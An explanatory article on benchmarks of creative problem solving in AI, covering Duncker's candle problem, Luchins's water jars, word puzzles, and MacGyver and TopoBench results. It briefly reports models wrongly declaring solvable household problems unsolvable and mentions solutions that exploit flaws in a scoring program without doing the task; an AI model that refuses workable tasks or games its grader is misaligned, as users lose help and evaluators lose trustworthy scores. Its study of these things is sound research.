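# Benchmarks of unconventional problem solving and creative tool use for AI systems

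## Fixation, insight and how a benchmark scores them

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks consist of problems with a standard method of solution, such as mathematics exercises, questions about a document, or bugs in a program. In a smaller group of benchmarks, the standard method fails or gives a worse result than a less obvious one. The solver may have to use a wine bottle as a rolling pin, ignore a misleading clue, reread a riddle, or write software it was not given.

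Researchers usually describe these benchmarks as tests of creative problem solving. Cognitive scientists generally define a creative solution as one that is both novel and effective (Benedek, 2026, in *Creativity*). Effectiveness is especially important in benchmarks because a computer can very easily generate strange ideas, and somebody still has to reject the ones that would not work. Most of the concepts behind the tests, and some of the puzzles, come from much older experiments on people.

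### The candle and the box

In 1935 the German psychologist Karl Duncker published a puzzle that later work often returns to. A person receives a candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks, and has to fix the candle to a wall so that it burns without dripping wax on the table below. Many people try to tack the candle to the wall or glue it there with melted wax, but neither works. The intended solution is to tip out the tacks, pin the empty box to the wall and stand the candle in it.

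Duncker gave other people the same objects with the tacks lying outside the box. German and Defeyter recount in *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children* (2000) that those who received the full box used it as a platform less often and took longer to think of doing so. Duncker argued that seeing the box full of tacks emphasizes its usual use, holding things, and that people then stop considering other uses. This failure to see that an object can serve a purpose other than its usual one is called functional fixedness.

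Someone who fails with the full box may be fixated, but may also be tired or may not realise that tacks can hold a box up. Only a higher success rate with the empty box points to fixation, because the two versions of the puzzle are otherwise the same.

German and Defeyter made the same comparison with sixty children aged five to seven. The children had to help a toy bear reach a shelf, using some building blocks, a wooden box and a few useless objects such as a coin and an eraser. A tower of blocks was too short unless it stood on the upturned box. When the objects came inside the box, 40% of the seven-year-olds used the box, taking 115 seconds on average. When the objects lay beside it, 89% did, in 29 seconds. Five-year-olds showed no reliable difference. These percentages are rough because each group had only ten children, but the same laboratory repeated the experiment with 100 children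 and found a larger difference among seven-year-olds (18% against 89%) and almost none among five-year-olds (64% against 65%). German and Defeyter favour the explanation that young children accept any deliberate use of an object as its function, while older ones have learned what a box is "for". If so, fixation results from knowledge, which is some reason to look for it in computer systems that have learned the ordinary uses of things from very large amounts of text.

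*Functional Fixedness in a Technologically Sparse Culture* reports functional fixedness even among Shuar adolescents in Ecuadorian Amazonia, who grow up with few specialised artefacts. However, Munoz Rubke et al. (2018) found that misleading knowledge about function made people get stuck on simple puzzles but played no role in harder ones. Failure on a long and difficult problem is therefore weak evidence of functional fixedness, at least in people. Michael Frank and Michael Ramscar gave Stanford students the candle problem on paper and found that underlining the names of the objects raised the share who solved it from about a quarter to about half. A benchmark that describes its objects in text can likewise become easier or harder depending on how it presents them.

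Psychologists have two main explanations for why people get stuck. One is that retrieval fails. A solver looking for a platform doesn't think of the tack box, because the properties that make it a good container (it opens and shuts) differ from those that make it a good support (it is flat and sturdy). The other is that the solver has to redescribe the object. In a puzzle by Norman Maier, two cords hang too far apart for a person to grasp both, and the solution is to tie a hammer to one cord and set it swinging. The solver has to stop thinking of the hammer as a tool for hitting and come, by some chain of associations, to think of it as a pendulum weight.

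Psychologists call the sudden arrival of such a solution insight. *Patient Characterization Protocols for Psychophysiological Studies of Traumatic Brain Injury* quotes Schooler and colleagues' definition of an insight problem, which has three conditions: an average person is able to solve the problem, that person will probably reach an impasse, and sustained effort will probably lead to an "aha". A benchmark can use such problems, and its designers can try to check the first condition. But a benchmark normally records only the answer, and a correct answer does not establish that the system went through anything like an impasse and a breakthrough.

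The Einstellung effect is a similar problem with methods, in which a familiar method keeps people from finding a simpler or better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it with water-jar puzzles, where people who had learned one method kept using it even when a shorter one would have worked.

### Three words and a fourth

In the 1960s, the American psychologist Sarnoff Mednick proposed a different account of creativity. He thought that uncreative people have a few strong, close associations to any given word, while creative people's associations are more even in strength, so remote ones come to mind more easily. His Remote Associates Test is based on this idea. Each item gives three cue words, and the person has to find a fourth that connects with all of them. For *tennis*, *same* and *head*, the answer is *match*, which is linked to each cue in a different way: it is commonly associated with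 *tennis*, is a near-synonym of *same*, and forms the compound *match head*.

The test has thirty items worth one point each, and its appeal is largely practical. *A Systematic Review of Creativity-Related Studies Applying the Remote Associates Test* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) points out that it is short, objectively scored and easy to write new items for, whereas a classic insight puzzle loses its value once people have seen it. The equivalent problem for AI systems is contamination, when test problems or their answers appear in a model's training data. It is less clear what the test measures. Scores rise with intelligence test scores, and Wu and colleagues describe a continuing dispute over which kind of creative thinking the test captures.

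That dispute uses a distinction from J. P. Guilford, whose 1950 address to the American Psychological Association Benedek treats as the usual starting point of modern creativity research. Divergent thinking produces many different ideas, as when someone lists uses for a brick, while convergent thinking leads to a correct answer. The Remote Associates Test is convergent in its scoring, since *match* earns the point and an ingenious alternative does not. But a person probably has to generate a range of candidates before checking them against all three cues, so solving an item seems to involve both kinds of thinking.

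Much everyday improvisation takes both divergent and convergent thinking. *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of household and outdoor problems, treats divergent thinking as searching for unusual uses of the objects at hand, and convergent thinking as reaching the goal efficiently with them.

### Affordances, distractors and red herrings

An affordance is an action that an object makes possible because of its physical properties. A box affords containing because it is hollow, and supporting because its base is flat and rigid. The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word, and people who write about AI often use it more loosely. Tian and colleagues, for instance, list boating, reaching high places and exercise as affordances of a paddle board, but exercise is closer to a purpose than to a physical action. The stricter sense is more useful for diagnosing errors,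 such as overlooking an affordance by not considering the box as a shelf, or assuming one that an object lacks by proposing to lift an egg yolk with chopsticks.

A distractor is an item in a problem that is not part of the intended solution. Tian and colleagues add distractors late in writing each problem, after they have ruled out the easy solution by, for example, specifying an object's size or material. Each distractor multiplies the number of plans the solver could try, even if it is not tempting in itself.

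A red herring is a distractor that suggests a plausible but wrong answer. The British quiz show *Only Connect* uses them in its Connecting Wall round, where contestants sort sixteen words into four groups of four and name what links each group. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) shows a wall that contains the words Churchill, Marx and Castro. They suggest a group of historical figures, but the wall has no such group. Every word on a wall belongs to one of the four groups, so the false element here is the category rather than any of the words. Castro, for example, belongs with Canal Street, Chelsea and Darlinghurst in a group of gay villages.

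Psychologists have also studied fixation with the Remote Associates Test, by showing people misleading words before or during an item. One hypothesis from that work is that a misleading word does more harm when it comes to mind more easily, for example because the person has seen it repeatedly.

### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark needs items, which are the individual problems, a scoring rule, and usually a gold answer for each item, which is the reference solution used to mark responses. Judging whether a score is high or low also requires a human baseline, meaning people's results on the same items.

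Alavi Naeini and colleagues collected 618 wall puzzles from fifteen seasons of the programme. The gold answer to each wall is its four groups and the names of their four links. Marking the groups is simple because only one arrangement is correct. A program can count the walls solved in full, count the correct groups, or give partial credit for words correctly placed together. Marking the names is harder because exact matching gives "Slang terms for money" zero against the gold answer "Slang for money". Alavi Naeini and colleagues therefore also measure shared words, on which the same response scores 0.86 out of 1, and similarity of meaning, on which it scores 0.79. Psychologists make similar allowances. In *Investigating age-related differences in semantic control mechanisms involved in creative cognition*, the experimenters corrected spelling mistakes in the Remote Associates Test and accepted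 very close synonyms of the target word.

A good solution to a practical problem, such as one involving a wine bottle, may look nothing like the gold answer, so responses can't be scored by matching them against it. Tian and colleagues had people judge whether each response would work and whether it was efficient. They also included problems with no solution, where the gold answer is an explanation of why the goal can't be reached.

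Human baselines draw on different groups of people. For the walls, Alavi Naeini and colleagues watched every episode and recorded the results of the contestants, who were quiz players selected for television. Tian and colleagues recruited 252 members of the UK public through a website for research participants. Each person attempted at most five problems, and the researchers drew one response at random for each problem to represent "an arbitrary person". People and models may also be tested under different conditions. *Challenging large language models’ “intelligence” with human tools* gave language models an Italian test related to Mednick's. People originally had fifteen seconds per item on that test, but the study did not record how long the models took.

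### Terms from machine learning

Nearly all the systems in these tests are language models, which are programs trained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They write by predicting one token after another. Large language models (LLMs) contain billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The text a user gives the model is called the prompt. It may include a few solved examples ("few-shot") or none ("zero-shot").

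Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, usually by rewarding correct final answers, to work through problems at length without being asked. This difference matters when interpreting older results, because models tested in 2023 generally answered almost immediately unless the prompt asked them to work through the problem first.

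Sampling temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. The model assigns a score z to every possible next token, and at temperature T the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1. At T = 0.5 these become about 94% and 6%, and at T = 2 about 67% and 33%. At T = 0 the program always takes the top-scoring token. Alavi Naeini and colleagues set T to 0 to make their results as reproducible as possible, and Tian and colleagues used 0.7.

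The temperature setting matters most when researchers sample several answers to the same problem. They may then report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that is right one time in five has a pass@5 of about 67%. Near temperature zero, the attempts are almost identical, so extra attempts add little.

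An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answers. Its prompt typically contains the problem, the response and either the gold answer or a list of criteria. LLM judges cost far less than human graders, but they also make mistakes.

### The main kinds of test

Physical tool problems derive from Duncker's candle problem. The system reads about a situation, or acts in a simulated or real one, and has to find an object whose affordances fit the need. Written answers need a grader who can tell whether the plan would work, while a plan carried out in a simulator or on a robot can be scored by whether it succeeds.

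Word puzzles are modelled on Mednick's test and the quiz show. They have one gold answer and a mechanical scoring rule, and their difficulty comes from remote links and red herrings. Riddles and brain teasers also have a gold answer, but solving them takes lateral thinking, which means dropping an assumption built into the usual reading.

Strategy counts measure divergent problem solving. The system gets a problem, often a mathematical one, with several valid solutions, and its score depends on how many different strategies it finds. A strategy is the approach behind a solution, not its wording or details, so two proofs that differ only in their variable names count once. Deciding whether two solutions use the same strategy takes judgment, and that judgment can affect the score as much as the choice of model does.

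Tool-building tests give an agent, a language model that can run commands and act on the results, a task for which no suitable tool exists. The agent has to write the tool, usually a short program, and then use it, whereas Duncker's subjects already had the box they needed.

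## What counts as a missed alternative strategy

A missed alternative is a feasible strategy, better by a criterion fixed in advance, that the system could have worked out but did not pursue. Wrong or clumsy answers can also have other causes. Abraham Luchins's water jar problem is simple enough to show what each part of this definition rules out, since it consists of only four numbers.

### The water jars

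In a water-jar problem, a person uses three jars of known capacity and unlimited water to measure out a target amount. In one practice problem, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100), or B − A − 2C. Luchins gave people several problems in a row that this formula solves, followed by "critical" problems that can be solved with either the formula or a shorter method.

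One critical problem has jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The practised formula, 49 − 23 − 3 − 3, uses four jarfuls of water, but 23 − 3 also gives 20 and uses only two. Nearly everyone who skipped the practice problems used the short solution on problems like this, while most people who had practised kept to the long one. When Luchins told people "Don't be blind", more than half found the short solution, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022).

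Many versions of the experiment end with an "extinction" problem that the practised formula cannot solve. With jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a target of 6, the formula gives 9, and only A − C gives 6.

### The four conditions

The first condition is that the alternative is feasible under the stated constraints. A − C is feasible because both jars are available and the rules don't require using all three. Pouring from a fourth jar that holds 20 units would be even shorter, but the problem provides only three jars.

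The system must also be able to derive the alternative from information it was given or has already learned. A − C meets this condition because it requires only subtracting one visible number from another. The condition is harder to check for a language model solving household problems, because nobody has a list of what the model has learned. Researchers can test it on the relevant fact separately, but a model that passes may still fail to retrieve the fact when it would be useful.

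The alternative has to be better by a criterion fixed in advance. In *Mind the Trap*, a study of meditation and rigid thinking that used the 23, 49 and 3 problem, Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran (2012) told participants beforehand to apply the simplest and shortest solution. Under that instruction, A − C, which uses two jarfuls, is better than B − A − 2C, which uses four. If participants had only been told to obtain 20 units, B − A − 2C would have been a complete answer, and it would be unfair to mark it down afterwards for its length.

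Finally, the system did not pursue the alternative. A solver that writes down A − C in passing and then drops it still meets this condition.

A participant in the meditation study who answered B − A − 2C got the right amount of water but missed an alternative, since A − C also meets all four conditions. A participant who gave the same answer after being told only to reach 20 did not miss one, because nothing made the shorter solution better. In another experiment, people learned at the start that one elaborate formula would solve all six of their problems. They worked quickly and kept using it even when a simpler one was available. They did so partly for speed and convenience and partly because they thought the experimenters wanted it, so it is hard to say that they overlooked anything.

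The effect persists even when the criterion is stated, though. Greenberg and colleagues also used a word maze built on the same plan, and strongly emphasised that the goal was to find the shortest route. Participants still scored about three out of a possible six points for rigidity before any of them had meditated.

### Four failures with the same score

A benchmark that records only the final answer can't tell apart several ways of ending up without A − C.

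A solver may miss an alternative strategy because they never thought of it. Functional fixedness and the Einstellung effect are supposed to explain this case, which is easy to fall into when the familiar method works. In *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure*, Ninomiya, Terai and Miwa (2022) point out that the practised method still works on a critical problem, so the solver has to start looking for another method without being prompted by failure. They tracked the eye movements of sixty students over fifty critical problems with five jars. While still using the practised formula, students who eventually found the shorter method looked more at jars outside that formula than students who did not find it. This difference was absent at the start of the task and appeared as the students repeated the procedure.

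The solver may instead have thought of A − C and rejected it, perhaps after miscalculating 23 − 3. In that case, the solver failed to evaluate the strategy correctly, and generating more ideas would not have helped.

Or the solver may have believed that A − C was forbidden, perhaps because every earlier solution used all three jars. If the instructions plainly allow two jars, the solver has misread them and A − C counts as a missed alternative. If the instructions are ambiguous, the fault lies with the problem. Language models can also be too cautious in this way. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and the smallest Llama 2 model often declared solvable household problems unsolvable, although a model could equally give that answer after looking for a solution and finding none.

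Finally, the solver may have lacked a fact. This is unlikely with the water jars but often possible in practical problems. People in the same study did badly at demonstrating refraction without a prism, which is very difficult for somebody who doesn't know what else bends light. A failure of this kind doesn't meet the derivability condition, so it isn't a missed alternative. A benchmark that counts it as one is partly measuring general knowledge.

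For a language model, "thought of" can only mean that the strategy appears in the model's text. That evidence is incomplete, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation that led to its answer.

### What existing benchmarks treat as better

Few benchmarks of this kind spell out all four conditions, but each has some idea of a better solution built into its scoring.

The simplest criterion is that the best strategy takes the fewest steps. It applies to the water jar problems and to chess experiments that Ninomiya and colleagues describe, in which experts could force checkmate in five moves with a familiar method or in three with an unfamiliar one. Tian and colleagues use a looser criterion for household problems, where a solution is efficient if it has no redundant steps and probably no other solution would take less work.

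Counting steps is less informative when the steps are sentences written by a language model. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) tested GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models on mathematical equivalence problems. Worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy but did not change how many steps the models took. Adding a request for step-by-step reasoning made the solutions longer. The study concludes that the models show mental sets, because people can solve the simpler problems in one step while the models needed several to reach higher accuracy. But if the extra steps make the answer more reliable, the one-step solution is not clearly better for the model. An Einstellung effect would also normally show up as a change in method after practice on particular examples, and the worked examples did not change the number of steps. No one seems to have published results of this test on current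 models.

The Connecting Wall puzzles that Alavi Naeini and colleagues collected each have only one solution, so there is no argument about what "better" means. The puzzles are weaker on derivability, because a player who has never heard of Darlinghurst may be unable to work out which group it belongs to.

Other benchmarks define a preferred object. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a household task with a missing tool and a set of objects, one of which has a part that can replace that tool. The benchmark includes a task only if a language model judges that no other object would be preferable on grounds such as safety and convenience.

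Some problems are easier to solve by insight than by enumeration. The usual example is the story, possibly untrue, that the young Carl Friedrich Gauss had to add the numbers from 1 to 100. Adding them in order takes 99 additions. Gauss noticed that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on all make 101, and that there are fifty such pairs, so the total is 101 × 50 = 5,050. The second method is obviously better for a child with a slate. But a system that can run a program can do the 99 additions almost instantly, so there has to be another reason for a benchmark to score the pairing trick higher, such as that it also explains the result.

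### Telling the cases apart

Researchers can separate the four failures by rerunning the same problem under different conditions. The table gives the expected result of each test if a single cause produced the failure, though in practice there may be more than one.

| Why the alternative is absent | Sample more answers | Give a hint | Ban the first answer | Compare the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
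| Never thought of | It turns up occasionally | "There is a shorter way" may be enough | It often turns up | The system prefers the alternative |
| Thought of and rejected | It appears in the working and is then dropped | A general hint adds little | It may turn up as a second choice | The system prefers its own answer |
| Believed forbidden | It is absent, or dismissed as against the rules | "You may use just two jars" is enough | The system may say that no other solution exists | The system objects that the alternative breaks a rule |
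| A fact is missing | It is absent, apart from lucky guesses | Only the missing fact helps | It is absent | The system can't tell whether the alternative works |

**Repeated sampling.** If a model uses A − C in some attempts and B − A − 2C in others, the short method is within its reach. The natural measure is pass@k, counting an attempt as a success only if it uses the alternative. Suppose researchers collect n attempts, of which c succeed. The standard estimator is

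pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one. If there are fewer than k failures, every group contains a success and pass@k is 1.

For example, suppose a model uses A − C in 3 of 20 attempts. There are 15,504 ways to choose five attempts from the twenty and 6,188 ways to choose five from the seventeen failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 6,188/15,504, or about 60%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 56% with the observed rate of 15% as p. This formula underestimates pass@5 on average, because the observed rate is only an estimate of p.

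A result of zero is harder to interpret, because a model that uses the alternative in 14% of attempts still has about a 5% chance of never using it in twenty attempts. A high pass@k can also come from guessing. On a riddle with four answer options, random choice has a pass@5 of 76%.

Maier (1931) used hints to sort 61 people working on his two-cord puzzle into three groups. Of these, 24 solved it unaided, 23 solved it after hints, and 14 never solved it. Maier found the second group the most informative because its members could use the idea once something suggested it. They had also had more time, so a careful experiment gives a comparison group the same extra time without the hint.

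Hints differ in how much they reveal. "Look for a shorter way" restates the criterion, "you needn't use every jar" removes an imagined rule, and "try A and C" gives the solution away. Researchers can give the hints in order from vaguest to most specific and record the first one that works. If only the most specific hint works, the system's success shows little beyond the ability to follow instructions.

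Banning the familiar solution, B − A − 2C, has much the same effect as an extinction problem, because the familiar method no longer works. Denial prompting, which some researchers use to count how many strategies a model can find, extends this by banning each new strategy in turn. A solver who finds A − C only after the ban could have found it all along, but the ban does not show whether the solver had already considered it.

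Bans also produce close variants of the first answer. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, a study of attention deficit disorder, mentions think-aloud recordings in which people working on the water jar problems kept starting from the wrong element even while searching for another solution.

In a comparison test, the researcher shows the system both B − A − 2C and A − C, without saying which is its own, and asks which better meets the stated criterion. If the system picks A − C, it can recognise the better strategy but failed to generate it. Some of the pairs should contain an alternative that doesn't work, such as B − A, which gives 26. Otherwise, a model that always prefers the unfamiliar answer would seem able to recognise better strategies.

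The tested system has to make this comparison itself. Qian and colleagues had a separate language model compare wrong answers with the gold answer, and it overwhelmingly preferred the gold answer. But they had also given it the benchmark's justification for that answer. The result is some evidence that the gold answers are good, and doesn't show whether the tested models would have recognised them.

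Asking a solver what it considered is less reliable than any of these tests. In the chess experiments, experts who failed to find the three-move checkmate said they were searching for other solutions, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares involved in the familiar solution.

A record of what the system examined can partly replace such reports. In one version of CreativityBench, models had to request each object's description separately. When GPT-5.2 chose both the wrong object and the wrong part, it had requested the right object's description in only 8% of cases, against 68% for Llama-3-70B. This gap doesn't establish that GPT-5.2 overlooked the right object more often, because it may have rejected objects without reading their descriptions. It was often able to choose objects that way, since it had requested the right object's description in only 30% of the cases it got entirely right.

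### Inserting a wrong start

Researchers can use hints and bans to try to repair a failure, or they can cause one deliberately and measure the damage. Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) took the second approach with grid puzzles in *TopoBench*. In one puzzle, Bridges, the solver links numbered islands so that each has the stated number of bridges, no bridges cross, and all the islands are connected.

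They first had a language model label the mistakes in the written reasoning of the reasoning model DeepSeek V3.2. Premature commitment, which they define as adopting a provably wrong configuration and persisting with it for at least three steps, appeared in 32% of the failed attempts. This does not establish that premature commitment caused the failures, since a model may commit to a wrong configuration after its reasoning has already gone wrong.

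The model had to continue puzzles whose opening moves had already been made. In the baseline condition, these moves were correct and covered about 15% of a solution. In the premature-commitment condition, they followed a wrong path that diverged at the first move and stopped before it obviously broke a rule. Each condition had 300 puzzles, divided equally between easy, medium and hard.

| Opening moves given to the model | Bridges, easy | Bridges, medium | Bridges, hard | Bridges, all | Undead, all |
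|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91.7% | 82.0% | 32.0% | 66.2% | 44.7% |
| Wrong from the first move | 93.9% | 43.0% | 8.0% | 45.4% | 33.3% |

The wrong start reduced accuracy by 20.8 percentage points on Bridges and by 11.3 points on Undead, a puzzle about placing monsters in a grid of mirrors. The model solved 74% of a separate sample of Bridges puzzles with no opening moves, so losing a helpful head start does not explain the drop on Bridges. On easy puzzles, the model did just as well from a wrong start, which it presumably had to undo. This is evidence against the possibility that it took the given moves as binding and so believed the alternative was forbidden. It seems to have been much less able to abandon a bad path on large boards, where recovery takes more backtracking, than on small ones.

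Results for other inserted errors show that an error's frequency can be a poor guide to its effect on accuracy. Repeated reasoning, in which the model goes over the same moves again, appeared in 33% of failed attempts, about as often as premature commitment, but inserting it caused no statistically significant drop on either puzzle. Inserting a single rule violation lowered accuracy by about 11 points on both, although such violations appeared in only 4% of failures. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that longer text does no harm by itself, but on Undead a control with random material of the same length lowered accuracy by 9 points.

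Instructions and worked examples meant to prevent premature commitment did not help significantly. The model solved 40% of hard Bridges puzzles without a sentence telling it to backtrack from dead ends, and 28% with it. That is a difference of only six puzzles out of fifty, but instructions to plan ahead or to check the answer had similar results. A hint test on a reasoning model therefore needs a control prompt with a neutral sentence of the same length, or any harm from the extra text may hide the benefit of the hint.

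These experiments cover one model and two puzzles, and they measure something slightly different from the Einstellung effect. The inserted path does not lead to a solution, so the model has a chance to detect the failure, whereas the water-jar formula B − A − 2C works every time.

### Hard cases

The 23, 49 and 3 problem has a third solution, 3A − B (69 − 49 = 20). It uses four jarfuls, as many as B − A − 2C. If A − C did not exist, a solver who gave either of these answers would not have missed a better one, because the two tie. Using fewer jars could be a reasonable tie-breaker, and would favor 3A − B because it uses two jars instead of three, but only if the criterion included it before anyone saw the answers.

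Greenberg and colleagues published a table of the shortest solution to each problem, but it omits this third solution. They knew that some problems had unlisted solutions, and excluded participants who used one on a critical problem. This keeps unlisted solutions from distorting a rigidity score, but a benchmark that did the same would discard its most original answers. A better response is to check whether the unlisted strategy works and how it compares with the gold answer by the stated criterion. If it does better, the designers missed an alternative.

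There may also be a better strategy that neither the designers nor the system found. It would still be a missed alternative if the system could have derived it, but nobody could score it, so benchmarks can undercount misses. Small puzzles avoid this problem because a program can check every combination. Of the 128 ways of adding and subtracting up to four jarfuls, only the three solutions above reach 20. Such a check isn't possible for open-ended tasks like flattening dough in a holiday cottage, because nobody can list all the ways to do them.

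The third hard case is an alternative that takes longer to find than it saves. Suppose each jarful takes five seconds and finding A − C takes a minute of thought. The short method saves ten seconds, so on a single problem the search loses fifty. Over fifty problems of the same kind it gains 440 seconds. Whether someone solving a single problem missed an alternative depends on whether the criterion covers only the finished solution or the total effort. Greenberg and colleagues asked for the shortest solution, so the minute of thought doesn't count. A company that pays for every token a model writes may well prefer total effort, and by that criterion sticking with a familiar method can be correct. The solver also has to decide whether to search without knowing if a shorter method exists, so it is fairer to judge that decision by the likely saving than by the saving that was available.

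### Better according to whom?

Someone could object that this makes a missed alternative a matter of taste. A teacher who wants pupils to practise a general formula may prefer B − A − 2C, and a cook may prefer washing a rolling pin to using a wine bottle. If the evaluator can always choose a criterion by which another strategy is better, then the judgment that the system missed a better strategy depends more on the evaluator's preferences than on the system's performance.

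The objection is correct that "better" has no meaning without a criterion. Once the criterion is "fewest jarfuls", the teacher and the cook will both count two for A − C and four for B − A − 2C. The claim is then that the system missed an alternative that was better by this criterion, and anyone who thinks the criterion is unimportant can ignore the result without disputing it. Fixing the criterion in advance also stops the evaluator from choosing the one that makes the system look worst. The evaluator also has to give the system the criterion, because otherwise the system may have been optimizing for something else.

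Some alternatives are better by nearly any criterion. For example, A − C uses less water, fewer jars and less arithmetic than B − A − 2C, so it is better whichever of these matters most. When the criteria conflict, as when one plan is faster and another safer, the evaluator has to say in advance how to weigh them or accept that neither plan is a missed alternative.

This reply works less well for criteria that can't be measured by counting. Two people who agree to prefer the safer and more convenient object may still disagree about which object that is, and an LLM judge's choice may differ from both of theirs. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a strategy is better in the intended sense, since some solutions exploit a flaw in the scoring program without doing the task.

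## Everyday problems that need an object used for something else

*MacGyver* (Tian et al., 2023) extends the idea of Duncker's candle problem to 1,683 household and outdoor problems. Each problem describes a situation, a goal and a set of objects, and the solver writes a plan in ordinary language. The original scores are out of date because the best model in the study was GPT-4, but researchers still reuse the problems.

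### Writing a problem in three rounds

Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 write the problems in a three-round conversation. In the first round, GPT-4 describes a simple situation, such as cookies in a tall jar that is too narrow for a hand. The solver has sticky tape, rubber bands, kitchen tongs and a pair of chopsticks slightly shorter than the jar. The easy solution is to use the tongs.

The second round adds a constraint that prevents the easy solution by making the tongs slightly shorter than the jar too. The third round adds distractors: a piece of string, a plastic straw, some napkins and a magnet. Taping the chopsticks end to end and wrapping more tape around the tip, sticky side out, might still work. The final text also doesn't rule out turning the jar upside down.

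To check that each round made the problems harder, Tian and colleagues collected GPT-4's answers to all three versions of 200 problems.

| Version of the problem | Efficient solution | Inefficient solution | Solution fails | Answers "unsolvable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (simple situation) | 39.1% | 36.8% | 24.0% | 0.1% |
| Second (constraint added) | 34.7% | 32.2% | 31.7% | 1.4% |
| Third (distractors added) | 25.4% | 37.9% | 35.7% | 1.0% |

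GPT-4's share of efficient solutions fell by 4.4 points when the easy solution was removed and by another 9.3 when more objects were added. The first drop is small enough that it could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, much of the difficulty comes from sorting through the extra objects rather than from seeing an unusual use for one.

### The human checks

Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, first judged whether each problem was solvable, unsolvable or too unclear to judge. Tian and colleagues told them that a solution had to be possible, safe and reasonable. If a problem was solvable, the workers also decided whether solving it efficiently required using a tool for something it wasn't designed for. Rolling out dough with a wine bottle counts as unconventional, while sticking a balloon to a corkboard with superglue doesn't.

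The agreement between workers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.67 on solvability and 0.77 on unconventional use. Kappa corrects for the agreement that people would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share expected by chance. If two workers each call 78% of problems solvable at random, they agree about 65% of the time. A kappa of 0.67 then means that they actually agreed on about 89% of problems, so roughly one problem in nine divided them.

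Tian and colleagues discarded another 7% of problems because at least one worker found them ambiguous or contradictory. Of the 1,683 that remained, 377 were unsolvable and 1,306 were solvable. Of the solvable problems, 1,073 (64% of the 1,683) called for an unconventional use of an object.

GPT-4 also drafted the gold answers. Its draft became the gold answer if all three workers accepted it, and otherwise a person wrote one.

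### What GPT-4 could do in 2023

On the 1,306 solvable problems, GPT-4 gave an efficient solution 18.9% of the time, a working but inefficient one 42.5% of the time, and an infeasible one 37.5% of the time. It wrongly called the remaining 1.1% unsolvable.

Tian and colleagues calculated the 18.9% using the lowest grade whenever the three graders disagreed about a solution, because a grader who doesn't know the best solution may think a mediocre one is efficient. This kept a single generous grader from raising the score, but it also let a single harsh or mistaken one lower it.

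Missed alternatives are most likely among the inefficient solutions, since the prompt asked for efficiency and the graders thought a better answer was possible. But a solution that follows the best strategy and adds a pointless step also counts as inefficient. The 42.5% is therefore an upper limit on missed alternatives among the working solutions, and the true share could be much lower.

GPT-4 did worse on the 377 unsolvable problems, proposing a solution to 58.2% of them. In one such problem, the solver has to change a flat tire with a broken lug wrench and a rusted pipe that breaks under force. GPT-4 suggested strengthening the pipe with duct tape and using it as a lever.

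### Where the human lead comes from

To compare people with models, Tian and colleagues sampled 323 problems. Graders put each answer into one of six categories, three of them correct: an efficient solution, a less efficient solution, and a sound explanation of why an unsolvable problem can't be solved. The human row below uses one randomly chosen response per problem.

| Solver | Efficient | Less efficient | All working solutions | Unsolvable, rightly explained | Total correct |
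|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random human response | 27.6% | 27.6% | 55.2% | 9.9% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4 | 24.8% | 35.5% | 60.3% | 2.1% | 62.4% |
| Claude 2 | 14.0% | 22.2% | 36.2% | 16.5% | 52.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 11.6% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 5.6% | 41.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.8% | 15.4% | 29.2% | 11.4% | 40.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 14.7% | 25.9% | 40.6% | 0.0% | 40.6% |

The human lead over GPT-4 is 2.7 points, or about nine problems, which could easily be chance. It comes entirely from the unsolvable problems, which people recognised more often by 7.8 points. GPT-4 produced working solutions more often than people did, by 5.1 points. Tian and colleagues note this and suggest that functional fixedness may explain why people found slightly fewer solutions. The study can't test that explanation, because it has no version of the problems designed to cause less fixation, as Duncker's empty box was.

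The total score is a poor measure of creativity if creativity means finding an unusual use that works, because it also counts correct explanations that a problem has no solution, which require no unusual use of an object. These explanations made up almost a third of Claude 2's correct answers. Claude 2 did better than people at giving them but found far fewer solutions than people did.

There is a case for keeping the unsolvable problems, because a creative solution has to be effective as well as novel, and somebody who tapes up a rusted pipe and leans on it hasn't judged effectiveness very well. A test with only solvable problems would also reward a model for never giving up. But these are reasons to report two scores, because a single total doesn't distinguish an inventive solver with poor judgment from a cautious one with few ideas.

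The unsolvable label can also penalise inventive answers. The workers' instructions include a problem about reheating takeout food with a car engine, flimsy foil, a rock, a can of soda and a cloth bag. It counts as unsolvable because cooking on an engine isn't safe, although a resourceful person might well try it. The basic prompt in Tian and colleagues' paper asks models for a feasible solution in few steps and doesn't mention safety.

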